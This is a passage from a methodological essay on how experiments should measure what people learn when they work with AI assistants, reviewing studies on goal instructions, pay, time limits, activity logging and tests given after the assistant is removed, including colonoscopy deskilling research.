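Educational psychologists distinguish mastery goals (improving one's own understanding) from performance goals (doing better than others). "Performance" here is unrelated to Soderstrom and Bjork's use of the word. Petrova (2026), in *Competitive students use ChatGPT to memorize trivia instead of actually learning*, describes an experiment by Laura Schmidt, Niklas Obergassel and Julian Roelle that compared the two. The researchers gave 104 university students 20 minutes to learn four concepts from social psychology with ChatGPT. They told one group to extend their own knowledge, and said the session would be a success if students felt they had learned a lot. They told the other group to learn more than the other participants and beat them on a final test. Students had to paraphrase their goal in writing, and the researchers repeated the goal every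 five minutes.

The mastery group explained the concepts better on the test, but the groups did not differ significantly on questions that required applying the concepts to new situations. In the chat logs, the competitive students asked for researchers' names, the years of famous studies and book titles, which they then worked into their answers. The mastery group asked for memory aids.

Both groups had the same 20 minutes with the same tool, so the instruction alone can change what people learn from an assistant. But wanting to beat others is different from wanting to finish quickly, and an instruction to work fast might harm learning more or less than an instruction to compete. The competitive students also reported more pressure and tension, though they had no less time. Researchers studying time pressure should therefore ask participants whether they had enough time, since a question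 about feeling "pressured" would also measure worry about being judged.

### Announcing the test

Hyde and Jenkins (1973) played people a list of words at a fixed pace. Some rated how pleasant each word was, while others checked it for certain letters. Only half the people in each group knew that a memory test would follow. Those who rated pleasantness recalled about two-thirds of the words, and those who checked letters recalled about 40%. Knowing about the test made hardly any difference.

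Warning people about a test can help only if it changes what they do with the material, and Hyde and Jenkins left their participants little choice about that. Someone with an AI assistant can read the solution, ask about it or just paste it in. A warning could therefore matter more in an AI study, and probably more for the people with the assistant, because the others have to work through the material anyway. If so, the warning would shrink the deficit. Anthropic reports that the developers knew a quiz was coming, so their deficit arose despite the warning and might have been larger without it.

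Whether to announce the test depends on the setting the study is meant to represent. Students usually expect an exam, but few office workers expect a quiz on a spreadsheet they have just fixed. Either way, participants with and without AI should be told the same thing, including, if the test is announced, that they will take it without AI.

### What a flat fee rewards

Paying people to remember something doesn't necessarily help them remember it. Craik and Tulving (1975) asked people a question about each word, such as whether it was printed in capitals or whether it fitted a sentence, and offered them different sums for recognizing different words on a later test. People recognized far more of the words they had considered as part of a sentence, but offering more money for a word made no difference.

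Those people couldn't choose to spend longer on a valuable word, but participants in an AI study can often take more time, and under a flat fee each extra minute lowers their hourly pay. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study took an average of 58.5 of the 75 minutes allowed, so their flat fee came to $154 an hour instead of the $120 they would have earned by using all the time.

None of the experiments described so far randomly assigned people to a flat fee or to payment by test score, so the size of this effect is unknown. Paying for scores also gives people a reason to cheat. It may be simpler to keep the flat fee and make everyone stay for the same length of time, so that no one gains by hurrying.

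### When students with AI learned more

Contractor and Reyes told participants to learn, tied some of their pay to results, and let nobody leave the session early. They recruited undergraduates at Middlebury, a selective American college, for "a study on learning" and did not mention AI in the advertisements. In each time slot they used two computer rooms and randomly chose the one where students could use AI. Of the 256 students who signed up, 211 came.

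Each student got one of three topics: blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Staff told them that their main task was to learn about the topic and that assessments would follow. They got about 30% right on a first test of five multiple-choice questions. They then had up to 35 minutes to study and to write an essay of about 500 words, working as they normally would on a college assignment. Everyone had a short introductory text and could search the web. Students in one room also had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open in a browser tab. Afterwards, all students answered five new questions without AI.

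The button that ended the session worked only after 50 minutes, so students who finished everything early had to wait, though they could browse the web. The on-screen timer malfunctioned in the first time slot, so the researchers removed it, and most students worked without one.

The students' pay was closer to the developers' than it sounds. Students earned $50 for attending both sessions, plus a lottery ticket for each correct answer and for each point on their essays, which graders marked out of ten. The researchers drew 30 winning tickets worth $100 each, or about $14 per student, so more than three-quarters of the pay was flat. Based on the average scores, a ticket was worth roughly 70 cents. In the first session, students earned about twice as many tickets from the essay as from the test after it. A student who let ChatGPT write a good essay therefore earned tickets whether or not she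 learned anything.

Students without AI got 56.3% of the questions right after studying, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points, or 0.27 SD. Another version of the paper reports a gain of 7.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. On a five-question test, 6.7 points is about a third of a question.

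About a week later, everyone took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, all without AI. Students who had AI in the first session scored 5.1 points higher on the test than the others, who averaged 49.5%. The difference was again 0.27 SD. Their new essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the gain in overall quality could have been chance (p = 0.14). The researchers had not told students that the second session would include a test. The sign-up form, Middlebury College's *Student Learning Research Study*, did mention "short assessments" when describing the two sessions, so an attentive student might have guessed. But only 5% looked anything up between the sessions, and fewer than 1% studied.

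Students with AI worked for no longer than the others, but they spent a 10% lower share of their time writing (the paper's introduction says 12%) and a 10% higher share reading and searching. The shift amounts to only about a minute and a half more reading and searching. If the whole 25.7-point improvement among students without AI came from those activities, 10% more of them would add about 2.6 points, so the shift probably explains less than half the gain. Students with AI also enjoyed the work more.

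Contractor and Reyes point out that students in the lab had few other uses for their time, whereas many students use AI to finish sooner. They therefore do not conclude that AI will raise learning in general.

### Explanations, ghostwriting and rule-breaking

Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort users by their ChatGPT logs. It classified 49% as using the assistant to understand the topic or get feedback, 32% as having it do the work, and 8% as doing both. The rest had only chatted about other things. Each row of the table compares one kind of user, including people who did both, with all the students who had no AI.

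| | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sought explanations or feedback | +0.44 SD | +0.29 SD | +0.05 SD | +0.22 SD |
| Had text written | +0.33 SD | +0.19 SD | +0.54 SD | +0.02 SD |

The essays follow the familiar pattern in which work looks good with the assistant but the benefit doesn't last once the assistant is removed. The test scores are less clear. After a week, the two kinds of user differed by only 0.10 SD, far too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 29 people in one group and about 40 in the other. The students who had ChatGPT write for them did not score measurably lower, unlike the developers who had it write their code.

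Even a clear difference between the rows could reflect differences between the students in them. The sorting into rows may also be unreliable, since the share who only had the work done for them is 32% in this version of the paper but 9% in the other.

Some of the same-day gain probably came from cheating. Nobody was allowed to use outside resources during the tests, but 4.9% of the students without AI admitted doing so or got caught, and access to AI raised this rate by 12.6 percentage points. Students who broke the rule scored 17.4 points higher than the others. If cheating accounts for that whole difference, it added about 0.126 × 17.4 = 2.2 points to the AI group's average, a third of the gain. Contractor and Reyes treat this as an upper limit, but it could be too low if the students who cheated were weaker and would otherwise have scored below average. The extra violations occurred on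 the first test, so the smaller gain a week later is more trustworthy.

### The average across experiments

Contractor and Reyes also pooled their results with 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD on unassisted tests. They included only experiments on students, which excludes the developers and the online participants who solved fractions. The gain therefore does not necessarily contradict the deficits in earlier sections, such as the −0.42 that Fan reports for another set of trials.

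The pool also mixes very different kinds of help. It includes mathematics students who used plain GPT-4 (−0.19 SD) and engineering students who had a structured guide to prompting (+0.86 SD). Some of the other experiments had teachers leading the sessions or tutors built for the course. An average over all of these doesn't predict the effect of a plain chatbot, and it is even less useful for predicting what happens when people are in a hurry.

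### Why the instruction can't take the credit

AI helped the students, who were told to learn, and hurt the developers, who were told to be fast. The two experiments differed in almost everything else too, so the instructions may not explain the different results.

| | Developers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 35 minutes, of which they used about 24 | 35 minutes, of which they used about 33 |
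| Instruction | Finish as fast as possible | Learn the topic, as for a college assignment |
| Use of AI | Encouraged | Allowed, and about two-thirds used it |
| Pay | $150 flat | $50 flat, plus lottery tickets for results |
| Early exit | Could move on when finished | Had to stay until minute 50 |
| Material | A new programming library | A scientific or technical topic |
| Population | 52 experienced Python users from a crowd-work platform | 211 undergraduates at a selective college |
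| Test | 14 questions on finding bugs, reading code and explaining principles, taken at once | 5 multiple-choice questions at once, then 10 more and an essay a week later |

The effects differ by about one standard deviation, from −0.74 to +0.27. Any of the factors in these rows could account for part of that difference, but two experiments are too few to determine how much each contributes.

The choice of test may matter a great deal. If students ask ChatGPT how CRISPR works, the reply may contain the answer to a multiple-choice question on the test, but seeing a correct Trio program doesn't teach them why a different program fails.

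The time limit could also have favoured the students with AI, as in the spreadsheet case. The students used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and those without AI spent more than half of that time writing. With an hour, the students without AI might have finished the essay and still read as much as the AI group.

Other experiments offer limited evidence on the remaining rows. Programming itself is unlikely to be the cause, because three of the experiments in the pool taught students to code and none found a clear deficit. In Bassner and colleagues' experiment, one of the three, students with unrestricted ChatGPT learned about as much from a Java exercise as students without AI (−0.01 SD). A setting devoted to learning doesn't guarantee a gain. The mathematics trial found a deficit among pupils learning a school subject, and Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) found no overall effect of AI access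 when 572 students studied a new topic and then took an exam without AI.

### Studies that change the instruction itself

Randomizing the instruction is the only direct way to measure its effect. Schmidt, Obergassel and Roelle varied the goal, but all their students had ChatGPT, so they couldn't measure how the goal changes the gap between people with and without ChatGPT. No published experiment appears to have randomized both the instruction and access to an assistant.

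Related studies have varied the advice that students get about using AI. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested two interventions with an assistant built for a university course. Encouraging students to use it increased reported use but didn't improve their midterm results. Guidance on using it to learn raised final-exam scores by 0.21 SD and the chance of a passing grade by 12 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues changed how programming students wrote their prompts but found no effect on the final exam.

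Advice like this covers how to learn with the assistant, while a learning instruction only sets learning as the aim. A researcher who put both in one message couldn't tell which had worked, and the advice wouldn't apply to a control group without AI.

### Wording the two instructions

The two versions should differ only in the goal they give participants. The learning version shouldn't tell people to take their time, because that would change how long they spend as well as their goal. The speed version shouldn't recommend the assistant, which the developers' instructions did. Pay, the time limit and what people are told about the test should also stay the same. If the researcher changes the pay along with the goal, the result will measure the combined effect of both.

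Everyone could start with the same text, here for a study like the one with the developers:

> You have up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks that use a library called Trio. Afterwards, you will answer questions about Trio on your own, without AI. You will receive the same payment whatever your speed or score, and everyone will stay until the session ends.

A separate line would tell people whether they may use the assistant, in the same words under both goals. Then half of each group would read the speed instruction:

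> Your goal is to finish both tasks as quickly as you can. This session is a success if your code works and you completed it in as little time as possible.

The other half would read the learning instruction:

> Your goal is to understand how Trio works. This session is a success if your code works and you could use Trio again without help.

Before starting, participants should write down their goal in their own words, as participants did in Schmidt and her colleagues' study. Researchers can then check how many understood it, without excluding anyone who misunderstood.

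## Recording how long people work and how much of the thinking they do

Whatever limit, pay and goal a researcher sets, participants still decide what to do with each minute. Suppose two trainees, Mara and Tom, each spend 20 minutes repairing the spreadsheet with an assistant (the figures are invented):

| Minutes spent | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the formula before asking for help | 8 | 1 |
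| Writing requests | 2 | 6 |
| Reading the replies | 5 | 2 |
| Editing the sheet | 4 | 3 |
| Away from the task | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

Mara has probably learned more about lookup formulas, but a researcher who recorded only total time would see no difference between them.

### What to log

Total time includes minutes people spend doing something else, so Wu and colleagues recorded how long the puzzle was off the screen in their logic-puzzle experiment. They excluded 14 people who had left the screen for at least five seconds on more than three puzzles. But people who leave the screen may be consulting another AI tool or a help page rather than idling. Keeping them in the analysis and reporting off-screen time for each group is safer.

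Wu and colleagues also excluded eight people whose reports of their AI use didn't match the logs, another sign that questions at the end of a study can't replace a record. But the survey asked about AI use only where it applied, so the exclusion probably removed people only from the AI groups.

Active time usually means the minutes in which someone types or clicks. By that measure Tom was active for 9 minutes and Mara for 6, because she typed nothing while working out the formula. Active time is a fair measure of how much people produce, but it leaves out silent thought and includes typing done without thinking.

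The control group never has to write requests, so the time spent writing them offsets part of the time the assistant saves. If the assistant saves Tom ten minutes of work but he spends six typing requests, he finishes only four minutes sooner. How much he thinks while writing a request depends on what he puts in it. Pasting in an error message takes hardly any thought, but he may spot the mistake himself while explaining what the formula should do. Studies should therefore log typed and pasted text separately.

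Reading time is harder to measure because a reply can stay open while nobody reads it. People without an assistant also read material such as help pages and search results, so researchers should record reading in both groups. Otherwise they might conclude that the assistant made people read more when it only changed what they read.

The time before a participant's first request to the assistant comes closest to measuring independent thought. But slow readers take a long time to make their first request even if they haven't begun to think about the problem, and the control group makes no requests.

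A researcher can calculate all these measures later if the software logs every keystroke, paste, request, reply and change of window with a timestamp. Adjusting the test scores for any of these measures would risk the same bias as adjusting for total time.

### Solo share

Wu and colleagues turned the time before the first request into a proportion:

solo share = time worked before the first request / total time on the puzzle

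A person's solo share is the average of their shares on every puzzle in the practice phase, and a puzzle on which they never ask for help counts as 1. For the spreadsheet, Mara's solo share would be 8/20 = 0.40 and Tom's would be 1/20 = 0.05.

In each puzzle, participants had to put six objects in the only order that satisfied five rules. They had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place but not which ones. They then saw the solution. Participants solved puzzles without assistance for about eight minutes, practised for 20 minutes, and finished with another phase like the first.

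Of the 124 people in the analysis, 42 had no help during practice, 43 had cheap help and 39 had costly help. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right, and each request revealed the position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during practice. Each request cost 0.1 points (about 1.5 cents) in the cheap condition and 0.18 points (about 2.7 cents) in the costly one.

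| | No help | Costly help | Cheap help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person during practice | none | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain in correct objects per minute, first phase to last | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle in the last phase | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains shrink as help becomes easier to get, which one would expect if asking for help replaces useful thinking. Everyone practised for the same 20 minutes, so total practice time can't explain the pattern.

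But the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap-help and no-help groups has a p-value just under 0.10 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.20. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.3 to 1.6 objects per minute, so cheap help could have done considerable harm or none. Even the effect of price on the number of requests was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. One reason may be that 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did.

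Solo share is the measure behind the earlier finding that independent reasoning, unlike the number of requests, was associated with improvement. In the researchers' model, working alone for one more of the 20 minutes was associated with later being about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. People chose how long to work alone, so this doesn't show that the extra time caused the difference.

Of the 124 people, 75 made no requests, so their solo share was exactly 1 by definition, and 42 of those 75 had no way of asking. Much of the association may therefore reflect the difference between people who asked and people who didn't, and have little to do with how long the askers waited to ask.

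Solo share can also be misleading about what an individual did. Someone who asks for one object after 10 seconds and then reasons for 90 seconds has a solo share of 0.10, while someone who stares at the puzzle for 90 seconds and then reveals every object in the next 10 has a solo share of 0.90. With a chat assistant, reading an explanation carefully would also lower solo share, because it lengthens the time after the first request. Researchers should therefore report the time before and after the first request, as well as what people did after it.

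A log should also link each request for AI help to a problem whose difficulty the researchers have measured beforehand, because a count of requests alone would hide which kinds of problems people asked about. In an experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked did better in training games but much worse on a later test without it. The losses came from requests on problems that were challenging but within the student's reach. Requests on problems that the student could never have solved alone did not cause the same loss.

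### Equal accuracy at a slower pace

In the last phase of the puzzle experiment, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly (p = 0.91). But the group that had earlier had easy access to help was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without help (p = 0.01).

Whether a study finds such a deficit depends on how it scores the test. At these speeds, people who had practised with cheap help would attempt 4.3 puzzles in eight minutes, and people who had practised without help would attempt 5.2. The two groups would score the same on the proportion of objects placed correctly, but the first group would score about 18% lower on the number placed correctly within the eight minutes. So a time limit on the test can produce a deficit that would not appear without the limit, even when nobody hurried during practice.

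People may work more slowly because they have to think harder about each step, because they are being more careful, or because they have got used to pausing for a hint. Wu and colleagues' model treats faster answers as a sign of greater ability, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and take speed for learning. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked with timers kept up the pace after the timers were gone. Participants who practise under a tight time limit may likewise rush through the test and score well on speed without having learned more.

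A ratio such as correct objects per minute can also reward guessing. A random order of six objects puts one in the right place on average, so someone who submitted a random order every ten seconds would get six correct objects per minute. The people who practised without asking for help averaged 3.86 on the final test. Wu and colleagues excluded one participant who had answered at random. Reporting accuracy and speed separately avoids this problem.

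### Less effort and better cover letters

A log of time and effort can't replace a test of learning, because less work does not always mean less learning. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found a case where such a log would have given the wrong answer. They had 2,238 adults rewrite a bad cover letter, then taught them five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. They randomly assigned people to practise on a second letter with an AI tool, practise on it without one, or skip practice. The tool instantly rewrote the letter according to the five principles.

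Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI, and most did so again the next day. A language model rated the letters, and its ratings agreed fairly well with two people's ratings of a sample of 100. People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD on the same day and 0.41 SD a day later. Readers who compared pairs of letters and chose which writer to interview for a job also picked the AI group slightly more often (54% compared with 50%).

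Longer practice does not explain the AI group's result, because that group spent slightly less time than the other group or about the same. People could practise for as long as they wanted. The paper reports that the AI group took 3.73 minutes and the other group 4.17, a small but statistically significant difference. Its supplement gives model-based averages of 6.62 and 6.76 minutes, which do not differ significantly.

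The difference in effort is clearer. People with the tool rated their effort at 5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for people without it. They also typed less, by 11% to about three-quarters depending on the analysis. But 95% of them changed the tool's letter before submitting it, so they weren't entirely passive.

People who practised alone did only slightly better than people who hadn't practised at all, by 0.09 SD on the same day and 0.05 SD the next, and neither difference was statistically significant. The tool therefore had little useful practice to displace. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have learned a good deal by fixing their own errors, so an assistant could do more harm there.

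To find out why the tool helped, Lira and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 2,003 people but replaced the group that skipped practice with one that only saw an example, a letter rewritten by AI that they could not edit. This group spent 2.3 fewer minutes than people who practised with the tool and 3 fewer than people who practised alone, and reported the least effort. Yet they wrote as well as those who practised with the tool and better than those who practised alone (by 0.37 SD). The advantage was still there a day later.

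So the tool probably didn't help by changing how long or how hard people worked. Seeing a good letter seems to have been enough, much as worked examples are enough to teach novices the steps in algebra. In a further experiment, people who searched Google for examples and tips wrote letters afterwards that were 0.46 SD worse than those of people with the AI tool, even though they spent 1.2 minutes longer.

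The result may not carry over to other skills. In the first experiment, the tool helped most with making letters easy to navigate (0.41 SD) and with formatting (0.36 SD), which people can pick up by glancing at a well-laid-out page. It helped much less with making them easy to read (0.17 SD) or respond to (0.13 SD). As Lira and colleagues point out, the final answer to a mathematics or programming problem doesn't show how to reach it.

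Participants also had good reason to learn, because they knew they would take a test without AI and could earn money for doing well on it. Lira and colleagues speculate that time pressure and competing incentives would reduce the benefit. The example-only group's results cast some doubt on the effect of time pressure, because its members learned as much in far less time. But nobody was rushing them, and someone who has to send a letter before lunch might not look at the example properly even for one minute.

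### Study time since ChatGPT

Experiments like these cover an hour or two, while learning platforms have records of ordinary study going back years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform. (Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns it.)

The records don't show whether a student had ChatGPT open in another window, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem on ALEKS requires her to read and manipulate a plot, which is much harder to give to a chatbot. If students had simply become faster, or the platform easier to use, the time spent on both kinds should have fallen.

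Time on graph problems stayed about the same. Among college students, time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. Over eleven quarters this compounds to the 26.9% decline mentioned earlier:

0.972¹¹ ≈ 0.73

High-school students' time fell by 31.3% and middle-school students' by 9.0%, while fifth-graders' time did not detectably change. This pattern is consistent with AI use, since older students do more of their work unsupervised.

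The researchers checked that explanation with a placement test that hundreds of American colleges use to assign new students to mathematics courses. Some students take it at a testing centre with a human supervisor, and others take it unsupervised. The time students took to answer word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but didn't fall at all in supervised ones. If students had become quicker at word problems, they would have been quicker at the testing centre too, so this is good evidence that the faster answers came from AI.

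Students also answered fewer word problems correctly under supervision. The software chooses most test questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only an extra question that it picks at random in each session. That left 6,698 supervised answers. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over the eleven quarters.

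Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall in the odds means a smaller percentage fall in the share of correct answers. If 60% of answers had been correct before, the odds would have fallen from 1.5 (0.60/0.40) to 1.125, which corresponds to 53% correct. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A harder curriculum or weaker students can't easily explain why results got worse in supervised tests and better in unsupervised ones.

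### Less time or less thinking

The two main results are that students study for less time and know less, but the data can't establish that the first caused the second. A student who pastes a problem into a chatbot spends less time on it and does less of the thinking, so the records contain no group in which only one of these fell. The study times and the test answers also come from different sets of students, and the researchers never observed AI use directly.

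The average fall in study time could itself have come about in different ways. Perhaps every student spent 27% less time on every word problem. Or perhaps students worked on 85% of the problems exactly as before and pasted the other 15% into a chatbot, finishing those in an eighth of the usual time. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which measures proportional changes, and on that scale the second possibility gives almost the same result:

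0.15 × ln 8 ≈ 0.31, and 1 − e^(−0.31) ≈ 27%

In the first case, students hurried through every problem, while in the second they didn't hurry but did no thinking on about one problem in seven. A teacher would respond to these cases differently, and they are opposite findings for a study of time pressure.

The full distribution of times would help to distinguish students hurrying from students pasting problems into an AI. If everyone hurried, all the times would get shorter. If some students pasted some problems, a separate cluster of very short times would appear and the other times would stay the same. Researchers who log time should publish this distribution, not just the averages. A short time still wouldn't prove that a student used AI, because people also guess and give up.

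### Workload in the colonoscopy study

The students were still learning mathematics. The main evidence that trained people may lose skill is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Four centres introduced AI detection in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared procedures done before the introduction with those done afterwards on days without AI.

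Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of patients (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

But the caseload rose at the same time. The study includes 795 procedures from the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 from the three months after, with or without AI, an increase of 74%. The true increase was larger because the researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in a comment for the Science Media Centre that a busier schedule could have given doctors less time or made them more tired, lowering detection without any loss of skill.

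Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for patients on the waiting list. This weakens Osmani's argument somewhat, because the study includes only diagnostic procedures. If these replaced screening appointments, the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than 74%, or not at all. However, the suspension could also have changed the mix of patients, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

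The number of diagnostic procedures rose, but nobody knows whether the doctors were more tired or rushed. The researchers had no data on fatigue or on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Withdrawal times would have shown whether the examinations became hastier.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract from a Montreal hospital, compares procedures early and late in a doctor's day. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of each day's first three patients and 40.9% of later ones, so detection did not seem to suffer as they got tired. With AI, detection fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. This evidence is limited because there were too few late procedures without AI to rule out a six-point drop, and because tiredness within one long day is different from the effect of three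 busy months.

In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, more than on days without it but fewer than the 28.4% before AI arrived. AI detection raised the rate by about 8 points on average in randomized trials, so if only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one might expect the rate with AI to be at least as high as the old rate without it. A heavier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas could explain the lower rate, since either would affect both kinds of day. But doctors who have stopped searching carefully may also miss more when AI is on, and the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance.

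The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

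A Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no comparable loss. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with it, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a significant change after adjustment for differences between the patients.

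Both studies may be right, because they differed in two ways. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so any loss may have been confined to less serious growths, some of which the Norwegian measure would exclude. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

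Doctors might also have shifted their attention without losing any ability. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects AI to spot polyps may concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall or on judging which growths matter. Budzyń and two colleagues, replying to this and other letters, describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

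Such a trial would need to record every procedure each doctor performs, including screenings, with each procedure's place in the day's schedule and its withdrawal time. Incomplete time records can mislead here too. Pedersen and colleagues had withdrawal times only for patients from whom the doctor took no tissue and removed no polyp. Comparing those times would leave out many patients in whom the doctor had found something, so they kept withdrawal time out of their main analysis. Eye tracking could show how actively doctors search, as the time before a request does for puzzles. In an earlier experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was also looking for polyps.

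## Testing people after the assistant is removed

In their Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues measured what doctors found over many ordinary examinations after the AI was removed. Most experiments give people one short test, minutes after the assistant is removed. The test's timing, its time limit, the choice of problems and the warning people receive can each create a deficit or hide one.

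### Choices that shape the result

Suppose the manager wants to know whether the trainee learned anything about lookup formulas from repairing the spreadsheet, and gives her another broken one the same afternoon. She may do badly because she is tired or annoyed at losing the assistant, and neither will matter next month. An early test can also hide a deficit. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, rereading led to better results than self-testing after five minutes but worse results after two days. A test a month later can hide a deficit too, because by then she may have forgotten so much that how she practised no longer matters, or a colleague may have taught her.

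Testing the same people twice would show whether the deficit grows, but the first test is also retrieval practice and could change the second result. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning some people to take only the early test and others only the late one.

As the puzzle experiment showed, a tight time limit on the test penalizes people who have become slower but no less accurate. But an untimed test with flat pay rewards people for leaving early, so those who have lost patience with unaided work will score lower even if they could have solved the problems. A generous test period that nobody can leave early avoids most of both problems, as long as researchers report accuracy and speed separately.

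If the second sheet contains the same broken formula, the trainee may simply remember the correction. That could favour either group. People tend to remember answers they have worked out, which helps those who had no assistant. But some of them may never have found the answer, while everyone with an assistant has at least seen it. A new sheet with a related fault is a better test of skill. If the fault is too different, though, practice won't help anyone, and the groups will score alike even if one learned more.

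Telling trainees at the start that they will lose the assistant could shrink the deficit, as could announcing the test. Telling them just before the test is too late to shrink the deficit and can only soften the surprise. If they get no notice, the removal disrupts only those who had an assistant.

Suddenly removing the assistant doesn't always reveal a deficit. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI tool suggested replies during live conversations. During outages, agents who had used the tool kept some of the productivity they had gained from it. The outages were not randomized. Agents could also see how customers reacted to each suggestion, feedback that a student copying an answer doesn't get.

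### Three experiments without a time limit

The fraction experiment described at the start is the first of three in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues. The second also used fractions, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The three experiments had 1,222 participants in total, who came from Prolific and earned a flat $2.60 or $3.40 for about 13 to 15 minutes. The researchers told them their pay did not depend on correct answers. They report no time limit, and their instructions did not ask anyone to be quick.

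People practised on 12, 11 or 5 problems, depending on the experiment, and the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. Everyone then got three more problems without the assistant. The AI group had read at the start that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, so only the timing of its removal was unexpected.

| | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Cohen's d | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
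|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more of them, but the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

### How exclusions inflated the first result

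In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Controls had to solve those problems themselves, while people with the assistant could copy the answers. The rule therefore removed the weakest controls but kept similarly weak people in the AI group. It excluded 43 of the 163 controls (26%) and 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%).

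A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Apart from those who failed the attention check, the excluded people had solved at most two of the 12 practice problems, or one in six. If they would also have solved one in six test problems, putting them back gives:

controls: (120 × 0.74 + 43 × 0.17) / 163 ≈ 0.59

AI group: (185 × 0.57 + 6 × 0.17) / 191 ≈ 0.56

The deficit falls from 17 percentage points to 3. The true figure could be higher, because people who failed only the attention check might have done well on the test.

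Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results and the attention check to decide whom to exclude. They excluded 41 people from each group, and the deficit was 6 points. It was about the same (78% against 85%) among people who had solved all three easy problems. The second experiment's d of −0.20 is therefore the better estimate to use when planning a similar study. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability takes about 390 people per group, whereas 80 per group would be enough for the first experiment's −0.45.

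The second experiment gave the control group a sidebar too, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and removed it before the test, so both groups saw the screen change. But the control group lost only solutions it had already seen, while the AI group lost a tool that could answer every problem.

However, the instructions now differed between the groups. They encouraged controls to use pen and paper and to "take your time", while they told the AI group that it could ask for hints, answers or solutions. The instructions in the reading experiment also told only the controls to take their time. Some of the deficit in these two experiments may therefore come from the instructions. The first experiment had no such difference in wording, but it had the uneven exclusions.

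### Repeated fractions and new texts

In the fraction tests, one of the three problems was identical to a practice problem, and the sum 2/3 + 1/4 appeared in two practice problems and two test problems. Controls who had worked out the answer, 11/12, twice in practice could reuse it on the test. Part of the fraction deficit may therefore be a generation effect, with controls remembering answers they had produced themselves.

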